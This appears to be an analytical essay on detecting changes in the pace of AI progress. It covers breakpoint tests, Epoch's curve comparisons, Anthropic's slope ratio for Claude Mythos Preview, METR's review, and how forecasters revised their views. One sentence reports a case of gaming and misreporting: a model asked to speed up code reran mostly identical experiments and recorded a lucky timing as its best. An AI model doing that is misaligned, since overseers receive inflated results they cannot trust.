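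BIC is convenient for comparing several shapes at once, but it does not limit false alarms to a chosen rate. With 14 results and normal errors, the 31% reduction in squared error that BIC requires for a kink is only slightly harder to reach than the ordinary 5% threshold for a kink at one fixed date. Because the program tries many dates, it will find kinks in straight trends more than 5% of the time.

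The program can also report a new slope from a single result. For the six scores in the invented series, a straight line has a sum of squared residuals of 21.6. A line that bends after the fifth model has only 1.5, because it passes exactly through the sixth. This 93% reduction is well above the 45% that BIC requires. But the kink could be anywhere between the fifth and sixth models without changing the fit. If it comes at the fifth model's date, the new slope is 26 points a year, and if it comes a month before the sixth, the slope is far steeper. The program has found one surprising score and reported it as a change of slope. Requiring at least three or four results after any kink prevents the worst cases.

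### How well does detection work on simulated AI progress?

All these methods have known properties in long, well-behaved series. Ho and colleagues tested a simpler detector on simulated data designed to resemble AI benchmarks, where they knew whether progress had sped up.

They simulated models whose true capability rises in a straight line until a chosen date, such as the start of 2027, and then twice as fast. In their example settings, 600 models are spread over ten years, and each model's capability has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. That is roughly a month of progress on the paper's original scale, where real frontier models had gained about 0.55 units a year. They also simulated 30 benchmarks that get harder over time. Each model takes a random quarter of them, and scores below 5% or above 95% are dropped.

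The detector estimates each model's capability from the scores alone, then fits a line with one breakpoint to the frontier models' estimates, choosing the breakpoint's date as part of the fit. It records a detection if the ratio of the two slopes exceeds a set threshold.

At the baseline level of noise, the detector detected a doubled rate of progress within two to three months when every model accelerated. Noise affected the delay most. Raising it from half the baseline to four times the baseline made the delay 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all the models accelerated than when only a quarter did. Larger accelerations made surprisingly little difference to the delay.

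Then Ho and colleagues ran the detector on data with no acceleration. It falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. At the average false-alarm rate, even if the detector caught every real acceleration, a positive result would multiply the odds that an acceleration had occurred by only about 2.6.

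The slope ratio doesn't reflect the uncertainty in either slope, which probably explains many of the false alarms. If five frontier results are spread evenly over three months, each with an error of 0.05 units, the standard error of their slope is about 0.25 units a year, nearly half the normal rate of progress. If the breakpoint is also chosen to give the best fit, a ratio of 2 can quite easily arise by chance.

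The delay of two to three months may also be optimistic for real data. The example settings provide about 15 models every three months, while in Epoch's real series 13 reasoning models set records in about two years, or one or two every three months. The formula printed in the paper applies the random error only to models before the breakpoint. If the code did the same, the new trend would have been unrealistically free of noise, although the paper's description suggests that all models had noise.

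Epoch AI's summary of the work calls the detection reliable and omits the false-alarm rate. It acknowledges that the simulations had a single sharp breakpoint, while a real acceleration could be gradual. Ho and colleagues are more cautious in the paper. They call the method ad hoc, recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation, and suggest borrowing better methods from sequential testing, which is designed for repeated checks of the data. On the real scores, their detector found a slope ratio of 1.95, just below their threshold of 2.

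### Epoch's test on four measures of progress

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared how well different curves predicted results that weren't used to fit them, rather than testing directly for a break.

The usual alternative is to compare how closely each curve passes to the data used to fit it. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) does this with METR's horizons. Of the versions of its model that it compares, one with S-shaped growth has by far the lowest error, and it predicts a plateau in the near future. The paper's stated reason for using this in-sample error is that there are so few AI models. That is a real difficulty, but a close fit to few results is weak evidence for a plateau that has not yet arrived.

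Epoch applied its out-of-sample test to the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, a mathematics index that it built from several benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. It fitted eight curves to each:

| Curve | What it implies |
|---|---|
| One straight line | A constant rate |
| Separate lines for reasoning and other models | A possible jump and a new constant rate |
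| A straight line or a line with one breakpoint, chosen by BIC | A constant rate, or one change of rate |
| A line with a logarithmic term added to its slope | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | Acceleration at a fitted power of time |
| Exponential | Growth in proportion to the part above a baseline |
| Hyperbolic | Infinity on a definite date |

Epoch's test uses an expanding window. It fits each curve to an early part of the series, with at least four or five results, and measures the error in the curve's predictions for the next six months. It then adds one result to the fitted part and repeats the process to the end of the data. The best curve is the one with the lowest average error. Epoch also calculated errors for other periods, from the next result alone to a full year, but chose six months as the main period beforehand. This was good practice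 because choosing afterwards would have let Epoch favour a particular curve.

To check how secure the best-performing curve was, Epoch dropped each result in turn and looked at whether another curve then performed better. For versions of the data with a value for every day, it dropped blocks of 10% instead. Any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials joined the set of best-performing curves. In a series of 20 or fewer results, one such trial is enough. Epoch describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test, so it has no false-alarm rate to compare with the 5% of a Chow test or the 38% of Ho and colleagues' detector.

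Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models performed best across the ECI, METR's horizon and the mathematics index. Epoch concluded that there was strong evidence of faster progress on all three than a single straight line from 2023 would give. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single line predicted it best.

Epoch could not determine an exact growth rate. On any one metric, several of the accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the best curve. These curves all show faster progress after 2024 than before, but six-month predictions are too short to show whether progress has since been steady or is still accelerating.

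The evidence for acceleration is good, but thinner than the number of fits suggests. Successive six-month windows overlap heavily, so one unusually strong half-year affects the errors in many of them. Counting only complete periods that do not overlap, from the first test to the study's publication, leaves very few:

| Metric | First fit ends | Separate six-month periods by April 2026 | Acceleration? |
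|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | June 2024 | 3 | Yes |
| METR's horizon | January 2024 | 4 | Yes |
| Mathematics index | September 2024 | 3 | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 | January 2025 | 2 | No |

The three positive results are also not fully independent. They cover many of the same models over the same months, and the ECI and the mathematics index both use FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME.

The winning curve relies partly on hindsight, so the comparison is not fully out of sample. Each prediction used only earlier scores to set the slopes, but Epoch decided to put reasoning models on a separate line after seeing how well they had done. A forecaster in mid-2024 would not have known to do that. The other accelerating curves did not need this hindsight and also did well on the three metrics.

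Epoch is cautious about what caused the change. Developers began using more computing power to run models, more reinforcement learning and longer written reasoning within the same few months, so splitting the trend into two slopes cannot separate their effects. The dates also do not match exactly, since Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* places the ECI's change in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out.

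The three accelerating metrics also focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on other work.

WeirdML V2 gives that warning only weak support. Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on working within the benchmark's tight limits on attempts and tools, and the test detected no acceleration on it. But this is weak evidence that progress stayed steady, because the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. That is too little to establish the old slope well, so the test could easily have missed a real acceleration. Epoch says the supply of benchmarks that cover a wide enough range of models limits this kind of analysis.

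## What happened after one model bent Anthropic's trend line in April 2026?

Epoch published its comparison of curves in April 2026, the same month Anthropic reported a bend in its own trend. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but offered it only to a limited set of partners because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In the model's *System Card* (2026), a document describing its tests and risks, Anthropic began tracking a slope ratio, which is the recent slope of its capability index, the AECI, divided by the earlier slope. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3.

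The slope ratio mattered to Anthropic because of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of stronger models. The policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. A ratio near 2 could mean that one of Anthropic's models had crossed that threshold.

### Why the ratio depended so much on the breakpoint

The AECI drew on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. For the trend, Anthropic used only its own record-setters and took the best configuration of each. It then fitted a line with one breakpoint, three times over, putting the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. An essay on the jump, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, lists the slopes for two of the three fits:

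| Breakpoint | Slope before, points a year | Slope after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

These are the two ends of Anthropic's range, so the third ratio lies between them. The earlier slope hardly changes with the breakpoint, so almost all the difference comes from the later slope, which is fitted to two or three scores.

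Suppose the new segment leaves the old line at the breakpoint and ends at the newest score. If that score is d points above the old line, the old slope is b, and the time since the breakpoint is T, then

slope ratio = 1 + d/(bT)

The quantity d/b is the surprise expressed as time. Anthropic later put Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above the old line, which at 15.6 points a year is 4.5 months of progress. The formula then gives these ratios:

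| Time from breakpoint to Mythos Preview | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| 2 months (Opus 4.6) | 3.2 |
| 4.4 months (Opus 4.5) | 2.0 |
| 12 months | 1.4 |

Mythos Preview is the same in every row, but the latest breakpoint gives the largest ratio because it divides the same unexpected gain by the shortest time. The ratios from Anthropic's own fits vary even more than those from the formula, for the same reason.

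The release date matters as much as the breakpoint. Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February, 61 days before the Mythos Preview announcement. Todd noted that a full release might have taken another month, and a three-month gap would have lowered the ratio from 3.2 to 2.5. But Anthropic had been using an early version of Mythos Preview internally since 24 February.

Even the size of the jump is uncertain. The essay gives scores of about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview, read off Anthropic's chart. A rise of eight points in 61 days is 48 points a year, about three times the old slope. A slope of 67.4 points a year would need a rise of 11 points in the same period. The essay suggests that the discrepancy comes from a misreading of the chart. The new segment may also have started below Opus 4.6's own score.

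### Anthropic's checks on the bend

Anthropic recalculated the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and used the spread of the results as error bars. The bars for Mythos Preview were wide but may still be too narrow. For a simple average, leaving out a random 20% of the benchmarks moves the result only half as much as drawing a new set of them would.

The company also removed families of benchmarks and groups of models, and found the slope ratio relatively stable. It then refitted the whole index for each past release date, using only the data available at the time. This check could show whether every new model looks like a break in the trend on the day it comes out. Anthropic describes the check in the card but gives no figures from it.

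Anthropic was most uncertain about its choice of benchmarks. It used the ones it tracks internally, and a different but reasonable selection could have made Mythos Preview look better or worse. Anthropic also said it did not know whether later models would continue the new slope, and recalculating past scores could not have settled that question.

### Why Anthropic didn't credit AI with the acceleration

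Anthropic accepted that its trajectory had bent upwards but denied that AI had doubled the pace of its research. Its most direct evidence was interviews with the people behind the advances it could identify, who had made them without significant help from the models of the time. This evidence is also the hardest for outsiders to check, because Anthropic kept the advances secret, though it gave external reviewers more detail.

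Anthropic also argued that a model's score reflects the work that went into building it, so if AI did speed up that work, the speedup came from earlier models and not from Mythos Preview. That is correct, and it matters for deciding whether Mythos Preview had crossed the threshold, but it leaves open how much Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had contributed.

In the first weeks of internal use, staff also credited Mythos Preview with major research contributions, but when Anthropic followed up, it found that in some of these cases the model had reliably carried out an idea that a person had specified. Anthropic admits that it followed up only on positive claims. The system card also describes a failure in which the model, asked to make some code run faster, finished by running about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code, and recorded an unusually lucky timing as its new best.

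The remaining argument started from technical staff's estimate that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Research also needs computing power to test ideas, so Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the overall pace, and that doubling it would take an uplift about ten times as large.

Economists describe this kind of relationship with an elasticity, which here is an exponent e:

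pace of progress = (research output)ᵉ

If an uplift of 40 is needed to double the pace, e is 0.19, and an uplift of 4 speeds progress up by a factor of only 1.3. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports a less reassuring estimate from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who thought an uplift of 4 would speed progress up by a factor of about 1.75. That makes e about 0.40, so an uplift of less than 6 would double the pace. However, Greenblatt thought the true uplift was only about 1.6. Todd calculated that this would produce an overall gain of about 1.2, which implies nearly the same value of e.

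The poll behind the figure of 4 was weak evidence. It was informal and opt-in, with 130 responses on Slack, and people chose from fixed options after seeing an example with an uplift of 1.25. Anthropic warned against treating quick answers to such a question as reliable.

Anthropic's conclusion about April was reasonable, since nobody had shown that the models available before Mythos Preview were useful enough to explain the bend. But Anthropic was less confident in it than in its conclusion about any earlier model. In an outside review published in May, METR (2026) also judged that Anthropic's previous argument, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion that there was very little catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research.

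### What readers made of one score

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* calculates what would follow if the bend lasted. It multiplies the steepest ratio, 4.28, by the two months since Opus 4.6 to get 8.6 months of progress. If METR's time horizon doubles every three months, that is 2.86 doublings, which would raise the horizon from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 87. For later models, the essay uses a ratio of about 3, roughly the middle of Anthropic's range, which shortens the doubling time from three months to one. The horizon would then reach 11,136 hours by the end of 2026, or more than five years of full-time work.

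The author put this doubling time into the AI Futures Project's model, which predicted that an AI able to automate all AI research would arrive in about February 2027. A doubling time of two months moved the date to August 2027.

The essay calls Mythos Preview a likely outlier and the one-month doubling time unlikely, though not impossible. Its arithmetic still shows how a ratio from a two-month window can produce an enormous forecast. Using the eight points read off the chart instead of the ratio would have put the jump at about six months of progress and the horizon at about 49 hours. The rest of the forecast comes from choosing one reading of the chart over the other.

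Todd considered four explanations. First, the score might be a fluke, or Anthropic might have been behind and caught up. Second, the company might have used an unusually large amount of computing power to train the model, and so brought forward a gain that it couldn't repeat. (Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a model about five times as large.) Third, the model might have learned general skills for long tasks, in which case progress would keep accelerating. Fourth, AI might already be making Anthropic's researchers much faster. Todd found the fluke and the large training run most plausible and didn't rule out the others.

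An outside estimate put the model on trend on Epoch's index, but a reader of Todd's post correctly objected that this was not separate evidence, because the estimate came from converting Anthropic's own scores to Epoch's scale. If a conversion only multiplies every score by one constant and adds another, it leaves the ratios between slopes unchanged, so it can't have removed the bend. The comparison line had changed. It now included OpenAI's and Google's models, which had been ahead of Anthropic's earlier ones, so the same score can be a large jump for Anthropic and an ordinary result for the industry.

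Todd then listed what to watch over the next three months:

- the 80% time horizon of Mythos Preview
- whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend on the ECI
- whether Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its faster rate
- better estimates of how much AI helps researchers
- whether the price of computing power kept rising

Publishing the list in advance made it harder to pick favourable evidence afterwards, but some of the indicators could move without any acceleration in research. Todd reported that OpenAI's revenue was growing by a factor of 3 to 4 a year and Anthropic's by a factor of 10. If two companies grow by factors of 3.5 and 10 a year, and the faster one starts with a tenth of their combined revenue, the total grows by factors of 4.2, 5.1 and 6.6 in successive years, even though neither company speeds up. Rental prices for computing chips had risen 30% in four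 months, after falling about 30% a year, but strong demand for existing AI products would also raise them.

### The next models gave mixed answers

Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the Mythos Preview announcement. In the Opus 4.7 system card, Anthropic put the new model about 1 point above the old line and Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above it. One point is just over three weeks of progress at the old rate, so a forecaster who had extended the steep line would have been badly wrong about the next model.

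Opus 4.7 was a weaker test than it looks. It was probably a smaller model from a cheaper product line, and it arrived too soon for Mythos Preview to have helped much with its development. Its result indicated that the April gain had not spread to Anthropic's other models, but not how the next model of the larger kind would perform. Opus 4.7 also never entered the record-only series, because Mythos Preview had already scored higher.

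Todd's first indicator was inconclusive. He expected a horizon of about 40 hours at a 50% success rate and 6 hours at 80%. Extending the trend for models since 2023 from Opus 4.6's 12 hours gives a 50% horizon of about 17 hours. METR's rough interval of 8.5 to 55 hours includes both the trend's 17 hours and Todd's 40, but not the essay's 87.

In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 were both close to the existing trend. So by early summer, Todd's second indicator showed no sign that the whole industry had sped up again.

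The AI Futures Project also reacted calmly. In its delayed Q2 update, published in August, it moved its forecasts only slightly earlier.

Evidence from inside Anthropic pointed the other way. The company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In July, Kwa (2026) estimated from this that AI coding tools had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and others at METR disagreed with it. Even if it is right, doubling researchers' effective output speeds up overall progress by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.3 with the two exponents above.

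Thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic estimated a speed-up ratio of at least 1.5 in September's Opus 5.5 system card and about 1.7 in the later Haiku 5.5 card. Both ratios are lower than any in April's card, but they cover more models and a longer period, so they are stronger evidence that the slope had changed.

### METR's assessment of November 2026

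METR spent 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November. Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code volume and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. It does not take payment for such work, but AI companies do give it access to their models.

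Its main estimate, the slope ratio of 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), came from the AECI with a breakpoint in October 2025. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's plainer statement that Anthropic had made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

The fit gained most from unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three recent models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training in July, August–September and September–October, respectively. Infobae reports that METR's ratio is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR included new models that Anthropic had not yet released.

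Including unreleased models makes sense for measuring how fast a company is progressing, and it avoids waiting months for launches. But it also puts three results, which may share errors, at the end of the series, where they influence the slope most. Unreleased models also have no release date, so they must be dated carefully. If a fit dated the newest models by the end of training and older ones by their launch, two months after training ended, a ratio of 1.7 over a year would come out as 2.0.

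When METR also varied its analysis choices, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. It was 1.4 when the fit included all developers' models, which suggests that part of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up, as Todd had suspected in April. The range is a better guide to the uncertainty than the 95% interval, which holds those choices fixed. METR also considered evidence it could not publish, and settled on an overall estimate of about 2 for well-specified tasks. It said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

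### What METR thought had caused it

METR was confident that training compute had not grown faster than before. This counts against one of Todd's two favoured explanations, at least for the year as a whole. A single large training run could still have contributed to the jump in April.

METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research. Infobae reports METR's estimate as about 80%, with wide uncertainty. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the old pace, the pace without it would have been about 1.2 times the old one. The estimate applies to October 2026. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution had grown since. Anthropic's claim that people made the advances behind Mythos Preview and METR's conclusion about autumn 2026 could therefore both be true.

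Staff reports of their own productivity had meanwhile risen steeply. The Indian Express reports that users of the most capable internal model put their uplift at about 12 on average, twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The next table converts these polls into an overall pace, using the exponents implied by Anthropic's and Greenblatt's estimates:

| Model | Self-reported uplift | Pace if e is 0.19 | Pace if e is 0.40 |
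|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Mythos Preview | 4 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Mythos 5 | About 6 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Internal model, October 2026 | About 12 | 1.6 | 2.7 |

METR's 1.9 lies between the last two values, but this is loose support. The exponents differ by a factor of two, and METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR also heard that researchers were using AI mainly as an assistant and that fully autonomous contributions were still minor.

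Readers can't check the causal argument because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that was not public, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal, and NDTV reports some disagreement within METR's team.

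The redactions make the 80% figure for the split between AI and other causes much less secure than the slope ratio of 1.9. The ratio comes from an index whose method Anthropic had described, even if many of the scores are private. The 80% figure rests on interviews, internal metrics and judgement, and neither METR's researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to interpret them.

### The replies

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He said in a statement, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that AI is speeding up the company's research but that it is hard to say exactly how much. He defended the redactions, arguing that revealing the source of the speed-up could help other developers go faster. He also promised a report in the coming weeks with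 Anthropic's own analysis, including where the company stood relative to its policy.

METR's second report that day reviewed the risk report Anthropic had published in August. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Whether it had depends on how strictly one reads the threshold. A ratio of 1.9 means nearly two years of progress in one, but if only 80% of the extra progress comes from AI, AI alone raises the pace to about 1.7.

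Forecasters were surprised to different degrees. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. Todd had been more cautious in April, but now extrapolated from Anthropic's automation data that Claude would be leading the company's internal research in mid-2027. thezvi thought the acceleration had been visible for months and changed his views only slightly.

### Could a single jump explain the ratio?

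Some readers explained the bend more simply as a one-time jump with Mythos Preview, after which the old slope resumed. thezvi accepts that this was a defensible reading of the public models but argues that the unreleased models rule it out.

A rough calculation shows how much the April jump alone could steepen a fitted trend line. It assumes that the underlying slope stays at 15.6 points a year, that results are spread evenly over the year from October 2025, and that a lasting jump of 5.8 points comes in the middle of that year. A line fitted to the year's results is then about 1.4 times as steep as the old trend if it has to start from that trend, and about 1.6 times as steep if it can start anywhere.

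A single jump could thus produce a figure of 1.6, which is most of the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card. It is slightly below METR's 1.9 but inside METR's interval. The results from the unreleased models support a steeper slope, as thezvi argues, but "rule out" is too strong for three results from one company. A second jump in the summer would also fit, and in a series this short, several jumps in a row look the same as a faster slope. Publishing the residuals of the individual models would help readers judge between these explanations.

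### How April's score did as a forecast

METR's ratio makes it possible to compare the readings of April with what followed. The table extends each of them by six months from Mythos Preview, again with an old slope of about 15.6 points a year:

| Reading in April | Points above the old line in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Noise | 0 |
| One-off jump | 6 |
| Slope ratio of 1.86 | 12 |
| Slope ratio of 4.28 | 32 |
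| METR's later ratio of 1.9 (1.5–2.8) | 14 (8–28) |

Of the cautious readings, treating Mythos Preview as noise did worst. Anthropic's models had moved well above the old trend line by October, so a forecaster who dismissed the result in April would have missed a real change. Treating it as a one-off jump gave a closer forecast, but one still below METR's interval. The forecast using the ratio of 4.28 was far too high, and it would have looked wrong within nine days, when Opus 4.7 came out.

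The ratio of 1.86 was nearly right, but no one could have known in April to use it. Anthropic calculated it from the same score that gave 4.28, and that score had large error bars. The longer window used for 1.86 helped by spreading the unexpected gain over more than four months instead of two. The close agreement with METR's ratio is also partly luck, because METR used an earlier breakpoint and the models that now support its ratio did not exist in April.

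The score was less useful for explaining the change or judging the rest of the industry. In April, Anthropic credited human research and Todd suspected a large training run. By October, METR attributed a ratio of about the same size mostly to AI, so a forecaster who was right about the slope in April could still have been wrong about why it would last. Applying Anthropic's ratio to AI as a whole would also have overestimated the change, since the ratio for all developers' models was 1.4.

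## How often have late changes in slope lasted?

The best-documented change in AI progress began in 2024, and METR saw signs of it before publishing its first time-horizon paper. In early work on models from 2023 onwards, the time horizon doubled about every six months. When Kwa and colleagues included only 2024 models, the doubling time fell to about three months. They thought forecasts based on such unstable results would not be robust, so they wrote 66 very short tasks that let them measure models as far back as GPT-2.

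### The acceleration of 2024

The abstract of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) gives a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and adds that the trend "may have accelerated in 2024". In its blog post of the same title (2025), METR also fitted a line only to models from 2024 and 2025, which moved the forecast date for month-long tasks about two and a half years earlier. METR offered this as an example of how its main forecast could be wrong.

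A revised version of the paper added o3, which was well above the long-run line. Kwa and colleagues still wrote that they had too few models to tell a faster trend from noise, and they called for a formal test. They also said the faster growth might not last, because developers had begun training models to carry out long series of actions and the easy gains from this might run out. On balance, though, they thought such training was more likely to speed up the trend.

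The next table uses three doubling times to project horizons forward from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest model in the first version of the paper. That model's horizon was 56 minutes in the METR results that Epoch AI lists.

| Doubling time | Forecast for 29 September 2025 | Forecast for 24 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (models since 2019) | 114 minutes | 136 minutes |
| 143 days (2024 models) | 161 minutes | 211 minutes |
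| 3 months (2024 models, without the very short tasks) | 293 minutes | 449 minutes |
| Best measured horizon | 137 minutes (GPT-5) | 289 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5) |

At the end of September, the best horizon was about halfway between the two slower forecasts. Eight weeks later, Opus 4.5 reached more than twice the slowest forecast. Its interval, from 109 to 1,225 minutes, still included all three forecasts.

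In spring 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo decided to wait for the summer's models, expecting them to show whether the trend had sped up. The plan was reasonable, but the summer's results were misleading. From o3 in April to GPT-5 in August, the horizon grew at a rate of about one doubling every 200 days, almost exactly the old pace.

Epoch AI later looked for a change in the slope of its own index by testing 5,000 possible breakpoints on the 17 models that set records between December 2021 and December 2025. The best fit had a change on 8 April 2024, with the slope rising from 8.3 points a year to 15.5, an increase of 85% that Epoch rounds to 90% in its summary. In METR's series, Epoch found a smaller acceleration, of 40%, starting in October 2024.

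Epoch's 90% intervals are 1.3 to 3.1 for the slope ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the change. The bend removes about 42% of the squared error left by a straight line, more than the 28% required under BIC with 17 results. Any search for the best date would produce some of that improvement by chance. In this analysis, Epoch compared the bent line only with a straight one and left smoothly accelerating curves to its later study.

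The newest model in the data came out on 17 December 2025, so Epoch published the finding at least 20 months after the estimated date of the change. METR's first public hint had come after 11 months. In Ho and colleagues' simulations, a doubled rate of progress took only two to three months to detect, but the simulated data included many more models. Epoch couldn't have run this test much earlier, because its index is scaled to GPT-5, which came out in August 2025.

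### How secure is the change?

The old slope is the weaker part of Epoch's comparison. Only 6 of the 17 record-setting models came out before the breakpoint, four of them within 14 weeks of each other in the winter of 2021–22. Their scores are also very uncertain. The interval for Gopher, the oldest, runs from 82 to 110, and Epoch AI advises caution with all scores from before 2023.

From Gopher to GPT-4 in March 2023, the record rose 22 points in 15 months, or about 17 points a year. Over the next year it hardly moved. A single straight line through this period averages a very fast rise and a near standstill. Epoch AI reports that its conclusions hold without the data from before 2023, but excluding those data leaves only GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus before the breakpoint, which is very little data for estimating the old slope.

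The new slope has much better support. The record rose 16.8 points in the year after the breakpoint, and then 16.3 points a year until the release of Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Epoch's line for reasoning models, fitted to data up to September 2026, still rises 14 points a year. Almost two and a half years after the estimated change, progress has clearly not returned to 8 points a year, though the exact size of the speedup is unknown.

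A similar change appeared in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that the institute shortened its estimate of the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7. The first rate multiplies task length by 2.8 a year and the second by 5.9. Two models then exceeded even the faster trend.

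The institute was right to be cautious about calling this a new trend, because two results aren't enough to distinguish a jump from another change of slope. But the two results are good evidence against a return to the eight-month rate. A forecaster could be more confident in the 4.7-month estimate without adopting a shorter one.

### Recent results that misled

The standstill before April 2024 would have fooled anyone who relied on the latest year of data. The table uses the scores that Epoch AI later estimated:

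| Year ending | Record at the start | Record at the end | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-3.5, 118.6 | GPT-4, 125.8 | 7.2 |
| March 2024 | GPT-4, 125.8 | Claude 3 Opus, 126.6 | 0.8 |
| March 2025 | Claude 3 Opus, 126.6 | o1, 142.3 | 15.7 |

At the end of March 2024, a line fitted to the past year's records showed almost no progress. The record then rose by nearly 16 points over the next year. Part of the standstill may have been measurement error. GPT-4's score has an interval from 115 to 133, and if its true level was 5 points lower, the rise in the year to March 2024 was about 6 points instead of 0.8.

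Late jumps have also misled forecasters in the other direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which 421 people predicted where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. OpenAI had just announced results for o3 that raised the record on two of the benchmarks sharply:

| Benchmark | Before o3 | With o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
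| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Some people forecasting SWE-bench Verified scores argued that scores climb quickly once a benchmark reaches the steep part of its S-curve. After o3's 17-point gain, the median forecaster expected another 16 points, but the actual gain was 9. An even larger jump on FrontierMath didn't mislead the forecasters.

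The forecasts don't show how each person used the o3 results, because the organisers added those results several weeks after the survey opened. A few forecasters were still working from the old score of 55%. The benchmark's flawed tests may also have held scores down. According to the review, they probably didn't hold scores down to 80%, but OpenAI's later audit implies a ceiling of about 84%, which is below the median forecast.

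### Forecasters who changed direction

Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the people behind *AI 2027*, have kept unusually good records of their changes of mind. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists their median dates for AGI, which they define as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
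|---|---|---|
| December 2024 – January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July – August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

During a year when AI capabilities grew at the new, faster rate, Kokotajlo pushed his date back by about three and a half years and Lifland pushed his back by about two and a half. Lifland said his July revision reflected corrections to the project's forecasting model and evidence that AI tools were slowing programmers down. He based his November revision on early results from a new model.

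Benchmark results explain only a small part of the change. With Lifland's settings, the project's predicted date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. AI Futures Project breaks down those five years as follows:

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can automate coding | About 2 years |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | About 1 year |
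| Experiments need computing power as well as researchers | About 1 year |
| Other updated settings | About 1 year |

Slower-than-expected growth in METR's 80% horizon accounts for 0.6 years of the last row, or 12% of the total. Part of the first row came from fixing a bug. Most of the delay therefore came from the forecasters changing their theory of how AI research speeds up, and very little from a change in the measured trend.

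In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought progress would more likely than not slow down within a year or two, as companies ran short of room to expand reinforcement learning. That could still happen, but Epoch's index showed no such slowdown by September 2026.

Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed the direction of the forecasts, moving Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's by a similar amount. The first reason the update lists is a switch to METR's larger set of tasks, which had shortened METR's doubling times mostly because old models were retested. So at least part of this revision came from remeasuring past progress.

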